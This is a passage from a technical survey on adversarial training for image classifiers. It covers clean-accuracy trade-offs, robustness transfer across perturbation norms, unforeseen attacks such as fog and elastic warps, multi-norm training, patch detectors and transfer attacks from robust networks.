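Bunzel counts two robust models that are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result depends on an approximate match, and in every exact match in that group the robust model is at least 0.84 points less accurate. Bunzel also mentions a CIFAR-10 model that is 0.17 points ahead, but that comparison is between a WRN-70-16 and the much smaller WRN-40-8. The ImageNet result comes from an exact match, but Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies of standard architectures from their original training recipes and left out improved versions, which may make the robust models look better by comparison.

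Differences in training data can also hide part of the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. About a quarter of the robust models for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used extra data. On the other hand, VanillaBench has no models newer than 2024, so it leaves out the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 95.76% on CIFAR-10.

### When clean accuracy improves

The budget and the way the network mixes ordinary and adversarial images greatly affect clean accuracy, even on the same dataset. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet trained by Tsipras and colleagues and a vision transformer trained by Rebuffi and colleagues.

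| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, attacked images only | 92.20% | 89.64% | 86.54% | 79.57% |
| ResNet, half attacked, all weights shared | 92.20% | 90.13% | 88.27% | 84.72% |
| Transformer, two tokens, using the ordinary one | 94.63% | 97.07% | 97.00% | 96.34% |

The transformer had more room to improve, because transformers tend to do poorly on small datasets without earlier training on a larger one. It also had separate tokens, so it's unclear from the table which difference mattered more. Even with separate tokens, large budgets can lower clean accuracy. On SVHN, the transformer's clean accuracy rose from 97.88% to 98.38% with a budget of 1/255 but fell to 96.18% with a budget of 8/255.

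Architecture seems to matter even when ordinary and attacked images share all the weights. *RobustART* (2021) found that training on batches with equal numbers of each raised clean accuracy for transformers and for MLP-Mixers, which divide a picture into squares as transformers do but use only fully connected layers. The same training lowered clean accuracy for convolutional networks. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) reports a similar split with one-step attacks at 2/255. The large EfficientNets are an exception, since they are convolutional but gained from a plain mixture. One-step training may have failed in the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues because they used a larger budget of 4/255.

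The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the size of the training set. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised accuracy when they trained on only a small part of MNIST, because the attacked digits made up for missing data. The benefit was weaker on CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet, and it shrank as they added images. With the full MNIST training set, a perturbation budget of 0.1 still raised accuracy from 99.31% to 99.36%, but a budget of 0.3 lowered it to 97.37%.

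## How well does the training hold against attacks it did not include?

Adversarial training holds up well against new attack algorithms that keep to the norm and budget used in training, but protects unevenly against other changes. Scionis and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network trained only on L∞ attacks. It labelled 66.5% of test images correctly under L∞ attacks at 8/255 and 62.7% under L2 attacks at 0.5, but only 7.8% when the attacker could make large changes to a few pixel values. Training on several norms narrows such gaps, though usually with some loss of robustness in each norm.

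An unseen attack can differ from the training attacks in its algorithm, its budget, its norm or the kind of change it makes. Different kinds of change include rotations, colour shifts, stickers, fog and blur. Norms describe these changes badly. For example, moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter most of its pixel values, some of them by a lot, yet the picture looks the same.

### New algorithms and larger budgets

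A new attack algorithm searches the same set of images as the one used in training, so it can succeed only by finding adversarial images the old one missed. It lowers accuracy most when the training attack was weak, as with the LeNet retrained on L-BFGS images and the networks that collapsed under one-step training. Networks trained on multi-step PGD lose much less accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 networks were only about one percentage point less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD.

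A larger budget adds images that the training never covered. To measure how far protection extends, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using eight kinds of attack at various sizes. They then scored each network on each attack at six sizes:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the best six accuracies)

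The best accuracies come from networks trained on that same attack, so a score of 100 means that a network resists the attack about as well as those networks do.

The L∞ attacks came in six sizes, from 1 to 32 grey levels. An ordinary network scored 7.3 against them. Training with changes of up to 1 level raised the score to 46.4, up to 4 levels to 72.1, and up to 16 levels to 89.1. Training therefore protects against changes somewhat larger than those it used, but not against much larger ones. Training with up to 16 levels also lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 74.5%, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary network.

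A network that is more robust than another at the usual attack budget can be less robust at larger budgets. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Scionis and colleagues measured 70.3% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ attacks, and 58.9% for one trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At larger L2 budgets, the network trained on all three attack types was more accurate.

### Why one norm does not cover another

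On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255 each allow some images that the other does not. The L2 attacker can change one of the 3,072 values by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit. The L∞ attacker can change every value by 8/255, for an L2 length of 1.74, while the L2 attacker can change at most 254 values by 8/255.

The L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, differs even more. A common L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, which lets an attacker move twelve values all the way from 0 to 1, or change every value by only about one grey level.

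The most damaging attack depends on how the network spreads its weights. The table covers three linear scores, each with a weight vector of L2 norm 1, and shows the most that each attacker can lower each score, assuming no input value reaches the limit of its range.

| Weights | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 0.018 | 1.74 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 256 weights of 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
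| One weight of 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

For an image with a score of 0.6, the spread-out weights resist L1 attacks but fail against L∞ attacks, while the single weight does the reverse. Training against L∞ attacks therefore favors classifiers that rely on few input values, and training against L1 attacks favors those that rely on many. The conflict may be less severe in a deep network, because training can also shrink the whole gradient, which helps against attacks in every norm.

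### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data, robustness to one type of perturbation rules out robustness to another. They used an artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues. It has one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time and, in the version described earlier, 900 weak features that each average 0.1 times the label.

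An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1 but cannot reverse 900 weak features, which would require a budget of 180.

Now compare two situations:

- The label is 1, and the L∞ attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.2. The strong feature is 1 with probability 95%, and the weak features average −0.1.
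- The label is −1, and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature. It is now 1 with probability 95%, and the weak features average −0.1.

The attacked images follow the same distribution in both situations but have opposite correct labels, so any classifier's error rates in the two situations add up to at least 100%. The same holds with the labels swapped. The error rate averaged over the two attackers is therefore at least 50%, no better than giving every image the same label. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

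They proved a similar result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. Suppose the features lie on a grid and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier that checks only one position misses the strong feature when the attacker moves it elsewhere. A classifier that ignores all N positions must rely on the weak features, which an L∞ attacker can reverse. The average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

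Both results apply to one invented distribution and require perturbation budgets large enough to reverse the features in question. Tramèr and Boneh do not take such problems as evidence that real images must behave this way, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the conflict remains in practice.

### From one norm to another in trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with one kind of image change at a time and attacked 1,000 test images with the others. The spatial attack tries rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Some figures in the table are calculated from averages they report.

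| Training | L∞, 4/255 | L1, 2000/255 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| L∞ attacks | 71.0% | 18.8% | 9.0% |
| L1 attacks | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | – | 82.6% |

Training on L1 attacks gave substantial protection against L∞ attacks, but protection in the other direction was much weaker. Robustness to rotation was almost unrelated to robustness to L∞ changes.

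On MNIST, training on L∞ attacks gave the network essentially no robustness to attacks in other norms. The network was 91.4% accurate under L∞ attacks with perturbations of up to 0.3. Its accuracy was about 12% under L1 attacks and 11.3% under L2, compared with 12.4% and 8.5% for an ordinary network. Gradient attacks had suggested much higher accuracy, and only attacks that use no gradients revealed the weakness.

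The cause was in the first layer, which had learned filters of the form

z = ReLU( α (x − ε) )

where x is a pixel value, α is a positive constant and ε is the training budget. Most pixels of a digit are black, so x is 0. An L∞ attacker can raise a black pixel only to ε, where z is still 0, and the filter blocks the change completely. An L2 attacker can raise a few pixels well past ε and switch the filter on. But the slope at x = 0 is zero, so a gradient attack has no way of knowing that this would help. The same mechanism probably explains why region search broke Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at L2 budgets where PGD mostly failed.

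Newer networks show the same imbalance between norms. The next table uses results from Scionis and colleagues, who tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each figure is the lower of two results, one from AutoAttack and one from their largest ensemble. An L0 budget limits how many pixels the attacker may change, but not how much each one changes.

| Training attacks | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
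| L∞, best network over all L∞ budgets | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.5% |
| L∞, ResNet-18 | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2, ResNet-18 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| L0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The two ResNet-18 networks give the fairest comparison because they come from the same group. Training on L2 instead of L∞ attacks lowered accuracy by 13 points under L∞ attacks and raised it by 39 points under L1 attacks. This fits the geometry, since L2 lies between the other two norms. Training on L0 attacks gave almost no robustness to attacks in any of the three norms.

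Robustness to attacks not used in training depends on more than the training norm. Two of the ImageNet networks, both trained only on L∞ attacks, would rank about equally on an L∞ leaderboard, with robust accuracies of 45.2% and 46.0% at 4/255. With an L2 budget of 3, one scored 4.8% and the other 25.6%. With an L1 budget of 40, the figures were 8.1% and 36.0%.

### Fog, snow and warped photographs

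The 48 networks of Kang and colleagues also faced changes that resemble real distortions. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, reserves six attacks for testing:

- L1 changes.
- Elastic, which bends the image by moving its pixels along a smooth field.
- JPEG, which alters the frequency coefficients used in image compression.
- Fog and Snow, which draw artificial weather over the picture.
- Gabor, which overlays striped noise.

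Each attack adjusts its settings to mislead the network, which makes it much stronger than randomly generated weather effects. Optimised snowflakes fooled the network more than random ones, even though they were often fainter. All attacks in the study targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and ran for 200 steps.

The table uses their score, where 100 means a model does as well as one given specialised training. The last column is the average score on the six reserved attacks. Training budgets are in grey levels, and an L2 length of 2,400, spread evenly, changes each value by about 6 levels.

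| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

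Moderate L∞ training tripled the network's score on attacks left out of training. Beyond 8 levels, more L∞ training raised the L∞ score but made the network less robust to those other attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that such networks fit L∞ changes at the expense of all other kinds. The score on the left-out attacks never fell back to that of an ordinary network, so the extra training undid some of the earlier gain but did no net harm.

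L2 training at 1,200 levels gave higher clean accuracy and a higher score on the reserved attacks than L∞ training at 8 levels. The L2 networks improved substantially on every reserved attack except Fog. Of these attacks, L1 is closely related to L2, but others such as Elastic, Snow and Gabor are very different.

According to the study's abstract, existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That understates the rise in score from 14.0 to 50.7, but 50.7 still means roughly half the accuracy that specialised training reaches. The results also depend on the size of the distortion. One L2-trained network seemed to resist the Elastic attack at small sizes but failed at larger ones, so a test at a single small size would have been misleading.

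A network can gain some protection without training on any attacks. AugMix, which blends random alterations of each training picture, raised a ResNet-50's average score on the reserved attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised its clean accuracy, but its score against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8. Training a larger network on about a billion extra pictures raised its average only from 13.4 to 19.0.

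Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) later created eighteen new attacks for a second benchmark, also called ImageNet-UA. *Position* (2024), which surveys defences against unforeseen attacks, points out that the benchmark's evaluation uses only eight attacks at three strengths, to keep the computation on ImageNet manageable.

### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to add the missing attacks to training. Tramèr and Boneh compared two ways of doing so. The "max" strategy applies every attack to each image and trains on the version with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the versions. Both require computation that grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

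With the max strategy on CIFAR-10, the network classified 61.1% of images correctly under both L∞ and L1 attacks. Separate networks, each trained against one attack type, had reached 71.0% on L∞ and 66.2% on L1, so the highest score to hope for was 66.2%. For L∞ attacks combined with rotations and shifts, the network reached 65.7% out of a possible 71.0%. Combining two defences therefore left accuracy about five points below the best possible, far from the total conflict in the theorem. The networks classified all their attacked training images correctly, so the shortfall came from weaker generalisation to new images.

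Results were worse on MNIST. A network trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together was only about 50% accurate when tested against all three, because it learned the same threshold filters and the gradient attacks used in training did not expose its weakness.

An attacker can also mix permitted changes, for example by using half of the L∞ budget and half of the rotation budget. For a linear score and two norms, mixing does not help. If the full budgets lower the score by D₁ and D₂, a mixture with share β lowers it by

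β D₁ + (1 − β) D₂

which is never more than the larger of D₁ and D₂. Rotations do not obey this rule, because they move pixels instead of adding to them. The experiments agreed. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%, but mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the second mixture lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%. A classifier can thus learn to resist two attacks and still fail against their combination.

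Maini and colleagues refined the max strategy. At each step of PGD, their attack tries one step for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Scionis and colleagues tested the resulting network, which was trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, against those attacks and also against L0 attacks. They scored each network by the area under its robust-accuracy curve, as a percentage of the area for an ideal that uses the most robust of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks on each image. Under L0 attacks, the three-norm network scored 64.6%, second to a network trained on L0 attacks, which scored 72.2%. The network that led under L∞ attacks scored only 36.0% under L0 attacks.

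But a network trained on L1 attacks alone reached 63.4%, so the protection against L0 attacks probably comes mostly from the L1 part of the training. At the usual budgets, the three-norm network was less robust than the L1-trained network under L1 and L2 attacks and equally robust under L∞ attacks. Over all L∞ budgets it did slightly better, with 45.6% of the ideal against 43.3%. The L2-trained ResNet-18 beat the three-norm network in all three norms. This comparison shows that a good recipe for one norm can matter more than including every norm, but it can't show that multi-norm training is useless, because the networks differ in more than their training norms.

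There is a geometric reason why training on L2 attacks may add little once L1 and L∞ attacks are included. Take a linear score m with weights w, and let M be the size of the largest weight. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the image resists an L1 budget of 12 if 12M is less than m, and an L∞ budget of 8/255 if (8/255)‖w‖₁ is less than m. Each squared weight is at most M times its own size, so

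‖w‖₂² ≤ M ‖w‖₁ < m² / (12 × 8/255)

The L2 distance to the boundary is m / ‖w‖₂, which must then be greater than √(12 × 8/255), or 0.61. That exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein use this kind of relation to reduce the computation needed for multi-norm training. They start with a network that is already robust in one norm and fine-tune it briefly on L1 and L∞ attacks. For a deep network, the argument holds only as far as the scores are locally linear.

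Training on attacks from more than one norm did little to protect against changes outside those norms. Kang and colleagues trained on L∞ and L2 attacks jointly, which took twice as much computation as L2 training, and the best average score on the reserved attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint training on L∞ and Elastic attacks never did as well against the Elastic attack as moderate Elastic training alone.

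### Perceptual distance and variation regularisation

Instead of listing more attacks, Laidlaw and colleagues changed the measure of distance. Their training uses LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two pictures produce in a neural network. In simplified form,

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

where φ stands for suitably scaled activations. The attack then looks for the most harmful image whose distance d from the original is within the budget. A slight tint or a small warp may be far from the original in pixel values but close in activations, so one budget can cover several kinds of change. How well this works depends on how closely the activations follow human judgement.

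Dai and colleagues took another route, called variation regularisation. Let h(x) be the features that the network computes before its final layer. Training adds a penalty on the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image:

V = max over x′ and x″ in S of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

Ordinary adversarial training only teaches the classifier to label attacked images correctly. This penalty also teaches it to keep an image's features from moving under attack. Suppose an unseen attack can move the features a distance of at most cV, and the loss can change by at most K per unit of distance. Then the attack can raise the loss by at most KcV, so reducing V lowers that limit. But a new attack may move the features in ways that have little to do with the training attacks, in which case c is large and the limit is not very informative.

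According to *Position*, the penalty greatly improved robustness to unforeseen, imperceptible attacks, and combining it with LPIPS training gave the best results then available. A stronger penalty gave more protection but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. *Position* also says that most of this research concerns imperceptible changes, and that there is little theory about which new attacks a given defence will resist. There is therefore less evidence that these methods work against visible changes, such as stickers or weather, than against small distortions.

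### New masks and new patches

Two recent studies trained classifiers on one visible alteration and tested them on others. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers for three epochs on ImageNet pictures, half of them overlaid with a transparent pattern of coloured polygons. This resembles the 2016 retraining, except that the patterns were not computed from the network's gradients.

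The protection carried over to new shapes. Patterns of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons fooled the original network on 38.7% and 46.8% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, but fooled every fine-tuned network less than 16% of the time. The protection also carried over to rotated and more opaque patterns. On a different pattern at twice the training opacity, tested with ten easy classes, accuracy was 26.2% before fine-tuning and 87.2% after, compared with an average of 93.3% for six people.

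The training held less well against new colours. A network fine-tuned on one colour scheme was clearly weaker on two others, and adding a second scheme to training helped with that scheme but only partly with the third. The network trained on random shapes in two colour schemes did best when shape and colour were both new. Fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, from 80.0% to between 75% and 77%.

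In the same study, Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether more training data alone gives broad protection. They tested 36 existing classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on colour changes, masks, replaced backgrounds, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. When they fitted the effects of data and network size together, ten times as much data lowered the attacks' average success rate by only 0.5 points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 12.5. The effect of data appeared larger, at 3.2 points, when network size was left out, because larger networks are usually trained on more data. None of the attacks adapted to the network, so the results measure resistance to unusual pictures more than resistance to a determined attacker.

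Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied adversarial patches, which are printed or pasted stickers that mislead a classifier. They trained detectors to recognise patched pictures, rather than training a classifier to resist patches. They trained each detector on only one of ten patches. On new pictures with the same patch, the best type of detector was about 99% accurate. On the nine patches left out of its training, the best type averaged 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on ImageNet. Convolutional features with the AdaBoost classifier were the most accurate combination for familiar patches but not for new ones.

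The best type of detector averaged between 73% and 86% on unseen patches, depending on the patch used in training. Combined changes again did more harm than single ones. Patches alone lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, and patches with scattered pixel noise lowered it to 12.5%. Kumar and Agarwal give no figure for the noise alone, so it's unclear how much of the second drop came from combining the two.

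### Attacks made on robust networks

An attacker who cannot see a classifier's weights can compute adversarial images on another network and hope that they transfer. Adversarially trained networks are unusually good sources of such images. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made adversarial images on four small ImageNet networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack had an L∞ budget of 16/255 and followed gradients averaged over versions of the image that brighten from black to the original, which helps the adversarial images transfer between different designs.

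The table gives the average accuracy of the networks under attack, on 2,000 pictures. A lower figure means that the attack transferred better.

| Network used to make the attack | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks made on robust networks worked better than those made on ordinary networks, by 35 points against robust targets and six against ordinary ones. The pattern also held between convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar robust features, so a change that destroys those features for one network destroys them for the others.

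The budget, 16/255, was four times the usual one for ImageNet, and all the robust networks came from one fast training method, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the usual budget or to stronger networks. Direct attacks are also very effective at 16/255. In the ImageNet experiments of Qin and colleagues, no defence reached 8% accuracy at that budget. Transfer therefore adds no danger when the attacker knows the weights, which is the case RobustBench measures, but it matters when the weights are secret. A developer who tested such a classifier only with images made on ordinary networks would have measured 48.1% accuracy here, and would have missed another attack, also made without access to the weights, that reduced accuracy to 13.2%.
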